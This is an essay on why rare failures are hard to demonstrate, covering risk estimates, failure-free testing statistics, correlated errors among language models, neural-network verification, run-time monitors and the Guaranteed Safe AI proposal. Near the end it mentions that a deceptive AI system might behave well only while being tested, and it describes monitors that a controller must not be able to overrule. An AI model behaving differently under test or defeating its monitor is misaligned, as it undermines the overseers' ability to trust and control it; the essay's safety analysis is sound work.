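Boilers and bridges had good safety records before anyone calculated how often they would fail. Of the four groups, only reactor engineers published a serious estimate of the risk while their industry was still young, and accidents then happened several times as often as they had predicted. The Shuttle's managers gave the lowest estimate of the risk of failure, and it was too low by a factor of more than 1,000.

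One remedy is to add a margin to the calculated risk. Benjamin and colleagues compared early and later failure rates for several rockets to see how much risk the designers had not known about. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, which engineers developed very quickly, the total risk at the start was about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas it was about three times. The Delta's designers started from an older rocket, the Thor, which failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. As a result, the Delta had almost no unknown risk. This fits Downer's account of how airliners became safe. It also means that a new design needs a much larger margin than a modest revision.

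Calculated risks have been more useful for deciding what to fix. If an analyst underestimates every danger by a factor of five, the total is wrong but the largest danger still tops the list. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, minor disturbances and human mistakes contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. The Lewis group complained in 1978 that the NRC had not changed its priorities accordingly. At Three Mile Island the following year, a valve stuck open and let water leak slowly out of the reactor, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling.

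The NRC used risk assessment more afterwards. In 1988 it required American plants to be able to withstand a complete loss of alternating-current power for a time, a danger that analysts had ranked highly. That year it also asked each operator to search its own plant for weak points. Operators could act on the results without believing the exact probabilities.

NASA also had a useful ranking of the Shuttle's risks before the Challenger accident. The Shuttle was due to launch a space probe carrying plutonium, so the agency had to study what might happen if the launch failed. According to Jones, the analysts found that the greatest risk came from the solid-fuel boosters, which had failed in about 1 in 40 launches. NASA replaced that figure with an assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. Jones blames the accident on NASA's decision to abandon risk analysis, but his own evidence suggests that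 the problem was officials overruling an analysis that had correctly identified the boosters as the main danger.

After the Challenger accident, NASA took risk assessment more seriously, but analysts could rank only the dangers they understood. In 1998 they estimated that a Shuttle would be lost once in every 234 flights. They had not appreciated the danger from falling foam, which destroyed Columbia five years later.

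## Can testing or backup systems show that failures are rare enough?

Unlike a risk assessment, a test can reveal dangers that nobody has thought of, because an engineer can count a system's failures without knowing what might cause them. But rare failures take a long time to appear in a test.

### Three divided by the hours

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To find an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence, an engineer looks for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

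e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T

After 1,000 hours without a failure, an engineer can claim a failure rate below 3 per 1,000 hours. To claim aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour in the same way, the engineer would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 31 years of flying by all the world's airlines. If the system fails once during the test, the test must last about 4.7 billion hours.

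In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission, which is a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see it fail once:

| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
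| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testers can rarely afford more than 10 copies of such a system, and a single failure gives only a crude estimate of the rate.

Fast simulation helps if the system rarely has to act. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to about 16 months. But a flight-control computer receives 10 or more inputs a second, so testing it at the same speed would still take over a million years.

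Even when engineers fix faults as they find them, showing that failures are rare enough can take far too long. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability fell from 98 per cent per input to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, they would reach the required level after removing 23 faults, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Programmers tend to find the most troublesome faults early, and those that remain can cause failures very rarely. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have appeared only once in 5,000 years of running.

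### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much longer a system that has never failed is likely to keep working. They described an engineer's uncertainty about the failure rate with a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence) replaces b with b + t₀ and leaves a unchanged. Averaging over all the possible rates gives the chance of surviving another t hours:

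((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

An engineer who starts with no useful knowledge can set a to 1 and b to 0, which reduces the formula to t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 99 per cent chance of running without failure for the next 10 hours, a 50 per cent chance for another 1,000, and about a 0.1 per cent chance for a million.

The formula depends on how the engineer represents ignorance. Other choices give somewhat different numbers, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that no reasonable choice can close a gap of several orders of magnitude. An engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, must more or less believe this before the test begins. Aircraft manufacturers can base such a belief on the record of earlier models, but the maker of a new kind of learned component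 has no such record.

### Do these statistics apply to software?

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, recommends statistical testing of software and includes a table of how many hours existing software needs to have run without failure. For safety integrity level 4, the highest, the table requires 3 billion hours at 95 per cent confidence. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, offers no guidance on estimating failure rates, on the grounds that the available methods did not give trustworthy results.

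Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, agree with DO-178C. Statistical tests usually assume that a program has the same chance of failing every time it runs. But a program with a counter that overflows at 65,536 will run perfectly 65,535 times and then fail. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without failing, and then fail on 29 February 2020.

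Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, had already given a partial answer. A faulty program always fails in the same circumstances, but nobody knows when those circumstances will next occur, so the time of the next failure is still uncertain. Littlewood also requires the test inputs to be representative of real use. Four consecutive years without a leap day are not a representative sample of dates, so the leap-year example shows a problem with the sampling more than with the statistics. But testers may not know that the date matters.

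The two sides disagree less than their standards suggest. Neither thinks testing can show that software fails as rarely as 10⁻⁹ times per hour, and Daniels and Tudor accept the statistics for some simple programs that keep no memory of earlier inputs. The example of the counter does not apply to a detector that processes each image separately, since it has no such memory, but the leap-year example does because the detector may meet a kind of scene its testers never thought to include.

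Daniels and Tudor would rely instead on careful development and formal verification, for which Tudor's company sells tools. They point out that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements. They attribute the 737 MAX crashes to bad requirements. This record is impressive evidence for the standard, but it is also a failure statistic, and it did not exist when the first of these aircraft entered service. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on all of its first 10 projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success on the next at 11 in 12.

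Leaving software out of a reliability calculation can also mislead analysts about where a system is most likely to fail. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a design in which a program and a mechanical part back each other up, while another part has no backup. The mechanical part has a failure probability of 1 in 100, and the part without a backup 1 in 100,000. An analyst who assumes that the program practically never fails will concentrate on the part without a backup. But if the program also fails 1 time in 100, and the failures are independent, the pair fails 1 time in 10,000, ten times as often as the part without a backup. Even a rough estimate of the program's reliability would direct the analyst to the pair.

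### A claim modest enough to test

At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, about 100,000 lines of code determine when to shut down the reactor in an emergency. The original requirement for this primary protection system was a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴, or one missed shutdown in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, experts agreed that the evidence supported 10⁻³ but not 10⁻⁴. After re-examining the safety case for the whole plant, they found that 10⁻³ was enough. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut the reactor down.

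Engineers can test a claim of this size. By the same calculation as for the 299 brake trials, about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below 10⁻³. For 10⁻⁴ the number is 46,000, and engineers ran a test of that scale on the Sizewell software.

Some programs allow stronger claims. Ashmore calculates that 4.61 million passed tests would support a failure probability of one in a million with 99 per cent confidence. His team's equipment ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so one core could finish in about four hours. The testing also needed an automatic way to recognise wrong answers, which the team had because they had written the requirements in a form that a computer could execute. A pedestrian detector has no executable requirements, so its testers need correctly labelled images, and millions of simulated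 images are useful only if the simulation resembles real streets.

### Miles without deaths

Driving needs much more evidence than Sizewell's protection system, but much less than an aircraft. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the best-known calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (three divided by that rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

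Commercial fleets have made this distance easier to cover. By the end of September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's own researchers reported that the cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. They had published an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal. In a study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

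Such comparisons depend on the benchmark for human drivers. People don't report many of their minor crashes, while Waymo must report almost all of its own, so analysts have to estimate how many human crashes are missing from the data. Underreporting matters less for serious injuries, which are usually reported to the police, and a modest error in the benchmark could not explain a 90 per cent reduction.

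The evidence about deaths is far weaker. Human drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would have had one or two in Waymo's 127 million miles. At least two people had died in crashes involving a Waymo car, although other drivers appear to have caused both. Counting those two deaths, the upper limit on Waymo's rate is about 5 per 100 million miles. Even with no deaths, the limit would have been 3 in 127 million, or 2.4 per 100 million, which is twice the human rate.

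A driverless car that avoids most serious crashes will probably avoid most fatal ones too, but it could also make rare, unusually deadly mistakes that people do not make, and its injury record would not reveal them. Small improvements in the death rate are especially hard to establish. If a fleet were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, it would have about 61 deaths after 7 billion miles, compared with 76 for human drivers at the 2016 study's rate. This difference is only just large enough to rule out luck with 95 per cent confidence.

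### New software and new streets

All these calculations assume the system stays the same. Littlewood recommends treating a safety-critical program as new after every fix, because the fix may have introduced a worse fault than the one it removed. Suppose a driverless-car company updates its software every 10 million miles. After 127 million miles, the current version has driven less than 10 million. If it has had no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate is at least 30 per 100 million miles.

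That rule is probably too strict for a small change, since consecutive versions have a lot in common. But Littlewood and Strigini know of no measure of similarity that an engineer could use to decide how much of the old evidence to keep. Retraining makes the problem harder because it can change any of a model's parameters, so the developer cannot identify a part that stayed the same. The developer can replay old scenarios to check that the new model still handles them, but this will not reveal failures in scenarios that nobody recorded.

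Distribution shift weakens the evidence even if the software never changes. Suppose a fleet crashes once per million miles on clear roads and 20 times per million in snow. It drives 50 million miles in warm cities, where one mile in 1,000 is snowy, and has about 51 crashes. Only one of them is in snow, so nobody would notice a problem. If the company then expands to a city where a fifth of the miles are snowy, its crash rate there will be 4.8 per million, up from about 1. The original estimate was accurate only for the warm cities. Littlewood notes that engineers have no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another.

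### Three voters

Since engineers cannot test a whole system to 10⁻⁹, they may try to build it from less reliable parts that they can test. Suppose three models answer the same question, each is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the system accepts the majority answer. In the worst case, any two wrong models agree with each other and outvote the correct one. If the errors are independent, the system is wrong with probability:

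3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent

Now suppose that a tenth of each model's errors have a cause that affects all three. The shared cause makes the whole system wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, and the remaining independent errors add about 0.02 per cent. The total is 0.12 per cent, four times the estimate for independent models. Adding more models cannot reduce the total below 0.1 per cent.

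Butler and Finelli explain why tests can rarely show whether programs fail independently. Suppose each of two programs fails about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, the risk is 1,000 times higher, yet a test lasting 100 years would have less than a 10 per cent chance of catching a joint failure. An engineer who saw no joint failures in that test might wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently and greatly underestimate the risk.

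### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programmers who work separately make independent mistakes. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. On average a version failed on about one case in 1,400, but several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a few kinds of mistake accounted for most of these joint failures.

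Programmers with similar training may misread a requirement in similar ways. Littlewood describes a less obvious reason why programs fail together: some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2 per cent of inputs are hard, and each of three programs gets half of the hard ones wrong, independently of the others. All three handle every other input correctly, so each program is wrong 1 per cent of the time overall. On a hard input, a majority of the three will be wrong half the time, so a majority vote is also wrong 1 per cent of the time overall, no better than one program.

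The real programs did benefit from voting. Daniels and Tudor cite Les Hatton's analysis of Knight and Leveson's data, which found that a majority vote among three versions failed 5 to 9 times less often than a single version. That gain is worthwhile, but it would have been nearly 500-fold if all the versions had failed independently at the average rate. An engineer who multiplied the failure probabilities would have overstated the benefit by a factor of at least 50.

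### Models that share mistakes

Language models make it easy to generate many versions of a program or many answers to a question. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that varying the model, programming language and prompt then takes the place of using separate human teams. Recent studies suggest that different companies' models share many weaknesses, though they might still differ in others.

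*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so combining the best models available may give a designer less variety than expected.

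Shared errors also make it risky to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used a strong model to grade other models' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake itself.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured the accuracy of a majority vote among 15 models on a legal benchmark. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because weak models had as many votes as strong ones. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, which often made it harder for the vote to correct mistakes.

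Correlation between voters' errors quickly reduces the benefit of adding more voters. N voters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, a formula that *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies to language models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different small models estimating unfamiliar quantities. At that correlation, 30 answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only about 1.7. The correlation might be lower for other tasks or larger models, but Kim and colleagues' results give little reason to expect better models to be more independent.

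### A million correct steps

In one case, voting has nevertheless let language models complete a task of more than a million steps without an error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves would make more than 1,000 mistakes on average.

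The researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model, for one move at a time. They sampled answers to each step until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and has only one wrong alternative, the correct answer wins with probability:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At an error rate of one in 1,000, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35 per cent chance of completing the whole puzzle without a mistake, and requiring a lead of three gives a 99.9 per cent chance. The researchers required a lead of three, and their system made every move correctly.

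The task was unusually favourable. Each prompt contained a complete strategy for the puzzle and the current position of the disks, so the model only had to carry out one small instruction. The mistakes were also mostly random. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. Some errors clustered in answers that were very long or in the wrong format, so the system discarded those answers before voting. One difficult step still took 18 rounds of voting.

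Voting cannot correct a step on which the model usually gives the wrong answer, and requiring a larger lead makes the error more likely. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes selects the correct answer 23 per cent of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2 per cent of the time. This can happen with a question about Colombian law, because many models give the same wrong answer.

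Even a perfect run of a million steps does not provide an airliner's level of assurance. If the steps count as independent trials, the 3/T rule gives an upper limit of about three errors per million steps. To support a limit of one error per billion steps, the system would have to complete nearly 3,000 million-step puzzles without a mistake.

### When the backup is shared

Physical backups can share weaknesses too. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had considered losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat a warning of it as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines once the aircraft had descended out of the ash. In 1996, the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced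 a number too large for it to handle. Control passed to a backup computer, but it ran the same software and had already failed in the same way, and the rocket broke up.

Extra parts can also introduce new dangers. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft to an explosion or a loss of all power is about 2.8 per cent. With four engines, a loss of all power becomes very unlikely, but an explosion becomes more likely, and the total rises to 3.9 per cent.

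Waymo's cars have remote operators as a backup, who can advise a car that is unsure what to do. The operators fell behind during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an operator to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but those waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

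Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once every five hours. That is 200 requests an hour, and the operators can answer 600, three times the normal demand. In a blackout, each car might reach a traffic light that is out every five minutes and ask for help at one in four of them. The fleet would then make 3,000 requests an hour, five times what the operators can handle. A larger margin would reduce the problem, but it would be safer to design cars that can cross a junction without waiting for an answer.

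Backups are more likely to fail independently if they work in different ways. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, by radar and by satellite, and a driverless car can combine cameras with radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Downer cautions that even these devices share an environment, so violent shaking, for example, may affect them all.

### A backup that might be perfect

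Littlewood suggests a way to avoid assuming that two systems fail independently. It suits designs like the one at Sizewell B, in which a simple backup stands behind a complex program. Instead of estimating how often the backup fails, engineers estimate the chance that it contains any fault at all. If it has none, it never fails. If it has one, they assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the main program does. Suppose the main program fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup is imperfect. Then the chance that both fail on a given demand is:

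10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

Testing the pair directly to this level would take about 3 million failure-free demands, whereas testing the main program takes about 30,000 at 95 per cent confidence. The calculation assumes that whether the backup contains a fault is unrelated to how often the main program fails. Littlewood considers this more plausible than assuming that two imperfect programs fail independently, because it does not depend on whether the same inputs are likely to make both fail.

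Engineers still have to judge the 1 in 100 figure from the simplicity of the backup and any proof that it meets its specification. A mistake in the specification could undermine both systems at once. For a car, the backup might be a simple stopping-distance controller, but a proof that it works would still assume that the sensors had detected the obstacle.

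## What can be proved about a neural network or a system that contains one?

A test covers only the inputs that engineers try, but a proof can cover infinitely many. The narrowest proofs about neural networks concern only their arithmetic. The most ambitious proofs would cover everything an AI system might do to the world, and they depend on much more than arithmetic.

### Every input in a region

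A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers, such as sensor readings, into another. To verify it, engineers choose a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and try to prove:

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

A program called a verifier searches for the proof. It may instead find a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y, or it may run out of time. For image classifiers, engineers usually try to prove local robustness. Here X contains every image that differs from a chosen photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and Y contains every output that gives the correct label the highest score.

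Many networks are built from neurons that add up their weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero. Suppose a toy steering network has two of them. Its input x is the car's distance to the right of the lane's centre, between −1 and 1 metre, and its output y is the size of the steering correction in degrees:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method tracks the range of each neuron separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which would require the car to be a metre to the right and a metre to the left at the same time.

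A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. Over this range, h₁ never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and h₂ never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

This proves the claim. The technique is called bound propagation, and in a larger network the verifier passes such bounds from layer to layer.

Straight-line bounds also become loose after many layers, so the verifier splits the problem into cases. If it considers x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately, one neuron is always zero in each half and the other needs no approximation. In the worst case, the verifier must check 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 10⁹⁰) for a network with 300 neurons, though good bounds rule out most of them early.

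### ACAS Xu

The first well-known success was with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of about 2 gigabytes. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then selects a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

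In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with a verifier called Reluplex. It proved that all 42 networks tested never advise "no turn" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the network's own aircraft. Another property took about 110 hours of computing, and Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on four.

Reluplex also found a mistake in one network. When the other aircraft was far above or below and the system had already advised a weak left turn, the network was supposed to continue that turn or cancel it, but for at least one input it did neither. Testers could easily have missed this input, since they can try only a finite number of combinations of the five measurements.

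These proofs cover the networks' advice and do not establish that aircraft will avoid each other. A network with the proved properties may still advise a turn that comes too late, or receive the wrong distance from a sensor. To prove that two aircraft stay apart, an engineer also needs a model of how they fly.

### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest between seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with splitting. The networks varied enormously in size:

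| Network | Fitted parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Drone stability controller | 275 | 6 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Predictor of wear in aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 |
| Classifier of small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16, a photograph classifier from 2014 | 138 million | 150,528 |

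The largest network, VGGNet16, did not necessarily pose the hardest problems. Some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, so a proof covers very few of the possible changes to an image, however many parameters the network has. Others allow every pixel to change.

Verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex. The competition allows at most six hours for a whole set of problems, and the usual ACAS Xu set contains 186. The networks satisfy the property in 139 of these and violate it in 47. In earlier rounds, the best tools solved essentially all 186.

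A meaningful success rate is harder to give for other networks. The organisers award 100 points to the best tool on each set, however many problems it solved. The people who propose the problems also choose their difficulty. For the vision transformers, they removed images on which an attack could fool the network or a simple method could verify it, and kept 100 of the remainder for each network. A tool's success rate on those images would not apply to images in general. These two networks also classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, so even with proofs of robustness around every image they get right, they would still misclassify about four in ten.

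Verifiers can contain mistakes too. In a competition between them, a correct result earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers ask for a counterexample and run it through the network. If every tool wrongly reports a proof, the error may go unnoticed. One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds after sampling many inputs, a method its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound.

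### Nobody can write down "pedestrian"

An ACAS Xu property is easy to state because the network's inputs already have meanings. "Straight ahead" is a range of angles, and "close" is a range of distances. A pedestrian detector receives pixels, which have no such meanings individually. To prove that it recognises pedestrians, an engineer would have to define the set of all images that contain one. Nobody knows how to write that definition, which would itself work as a pedestrian detector.

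Local robustness is a substitute, but it covers very little. The vision transformer problems let each pixel change by 1/255 of its full range, a change too small for people to see. When a pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than that. Engineers could therefore prove robustness around a million photographs without proving anything about the next pedestrian the car meets.

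A more ambitious set of problems in the competition joins two networks. The first was trained to generate a picture of a vehicle ahead from the vehicle's distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and the second estimates the distance from the picture. The combined network has only five inputs, so a verifier can try to prove that the estimate is close to the true distance for every picture generated from a given range of inputs. This property is much closer to what a driver cares about. However, a proof would cover only pictures that the generator can produce, and would not show that a real camera produces similar ones.

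### Conformal prediction

Statistical theorems can provide guarantees without analysis of the network itself. The best-known method is conformal prediction, which uses a network's past errors to put a margin around its next answer.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead. An engineer collects 99 new cases with known distances, called calibration cases, and finds that the worst overestimate was 4 metres. The system then subtracts 4 metres from every estimate. By the theorem, there is at most a 1 per cent chance that the car ahead in the next case is closer than the adjusted distance.

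The proof combines the new error with the 99 old ones. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, the new error is as likely as any other to be the largest. The probability that it exceeds all the others is therefore at most 1 in 100. The argument works for any network, including one with 138 million parameters. NNV, one tool in the competition, uses conformal prediction for networks too large for its other methods, although Kaulen and colleagues note that it then provides only a probabilistic guarantee.

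More generally, the engineer chooses an acceptable error level a, sorts the n calibration errors from smallest to largest, and uses the one in position k as the margin, where k is (n + 1)(1 − a) rounded up. With 999 cases and an error level of 1 per cent, k is 990, so the engineer can ignore the nine largest errors. But there is no error in position n + 1, so k cannot be greater than n:

(n + 1)(1 − a) ≤ n, which means n ≥ 1/a − 1

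An error level of 10 per cent needs at least 9 calibration cases, 1 per cent needs 99, and 10⁻⁹ needs 999,999,999. With fewer cases, the theorem supports only an infinite margin, so the car would have to assume that every obstacle might already be touching it. These cases are predictions, not flight hours, but the theorem does not avoid the amount of data that failure-free testing requires.

The engineer may want more data than the minimum. The 1 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 cases that the engineer might have collected, and an unlucky set may contain no large errors. A particular set has about a 5 per cent chance of producing a margin that fails more than 3 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the margin fails at most 1 per cent of the time, the engineer needs 299 cases, the same number as in the brake trials.

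The margin's overall failure rate is an average, like a benchmark score, so the margin can fail much more often at night than it does overall. An engineer can fix this by calibrating separately for the night, but would need a separate set of cases for every condition that matters, and can't collect one for a condition that nobody has thought of.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail on the road. A thousand consecutive video frames of one street are not exchangeable with a frame from another city, nor are calibration cases from summer with cases from winter. A car's own behaviour can also break the assumption, if other drivers learn that it leaves large gaps and start to cut in. Researchers have developed versions of the method that adjust for some kinds of distribution shift, but these need either information about the shift or feedback on recent errors, which a car can't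 safely wait for when the errors are collisions.

### A monitor and a fallback

Engineers can also prove properties of the system around a learned controller without verifying the controller itself. In run-time assurance, a simple monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a simple fallback controller before the situation becomes unrecoverable. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an influential version, called Simplex, in the 1990s.

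Suppose a neural network drives a car towards a stationary obstacle at 80 km/h. The fallback is full braking, which needs about 35 metres, as in the earlier stopping-distance proof. The monitor checks the distance ten times a second, and the network might accelerate between checks, so the monitor cannot wait until 35 metres remain. If the car can gain at most 3 metres per second every second, it could travel 2.2 metres before the next check and then need 36.2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to start braking when the obstacle is about 38.5 metres away.

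The general proof works by induction. A situation is recoverable if the fallback can keep the car safe from there. The monitor leaves the network in control only if every situation that the car could reach before the next check is recoverable. If the car starts in a recoverable situation, it will be in one at the next check, and at every check after that. The proof uses nothing about the network except the physical limits on what it can make the car do. Developers can therefore retrain the network every week without weakening the proof, but they would have to repeat many of their tests each time.

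The monitor and fallback have to meet several conditions:

- The monitor must know the distance and speed, or at least how wrong its measurements might be. If its radar can overestimate distance by 2 metres, it must brake 2 metres earlier.
- The fallback must work in every situation that the monitor treats as recoverable. On a wet road that doubles the braking distance, a monitor set for a dry road will act too late.
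- The monitor must finish each check on time, and the network must not be able to delay or overrule it. A shared processor or power supply could disable both.
- There must be a safe state to reach. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and Waymo's cars blocked streets when many of them stopped at once.

Other drivers make the proof harder. If another car can swerve into the lane 10 metres ahead at any moment, no situation at 80 km/h is recoverable, and the monitor would never let the car reach that speed. So engineers have to assume some limit on how badly other people will drive. A strict limit lets the car keep up with traffic, but the proof does not apply whenever somebody exceeds that limit.

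Run-time assurance reduces the pedestrian problem, because the monitor only has to detect that something solid is in the way, not recognise it as a pedestrian. An engineer can write down the specification "do not hit anything solid". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point, that engineers can formalise the safety of a whole vehicle even when they cannot formalise what its object detector should do. But such a monitor may brake for a steel plate or a drifting plastic bag, and a designer who wants it to ignore harmless objects will probably need a learned detector again.

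The US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system of this kind since 2014, with the pilot in the role of the unverified controller. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot has lost consciousness in a tight turn, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It cannot protect a pilot from a mast that is missing from the map. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

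If the conditions sometimes fail, the result is a probability rather than a proof. Suppose the network puts the car in danger once in 100 hours, and the monitor or fallback then fails one time in 10,000. The car has a dangerous failure once in a million hours. To reach once in a billion hours, the monitor and fallback could fail only once in 10 million demands. That rate must hold for the demands the network actually creates, because a monitor that handles ordinary emergencies well may do badly in the strange situations that confuse a network.

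### Guaranteed Safe AI

Run-time assurance for a car needs a model of one vehicle on one road. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to extend this kind of reasoning to very capable AI systems. Tests alone cannot provide high confidence, they argue, because testers may miss serious failures and a deceptive system might behave well only while it is being tested. They define a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components:

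- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that is relevant to safety, and should overestimate the danger where it cannot be exact.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It should reflect the level of risk that society has chosen, ideally after public deliberation.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, with a proof, a bound on the probability of failure or a comparable assurance.

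This proposal differs from the proofs about ACAS Xu in that it includes a world model. The model lets a verifier relate a network's inputs to outcomes, such as whether somebody is hurt, instead of only to the network's outputs.

The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. A few of the levels show how wide the range is:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
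|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
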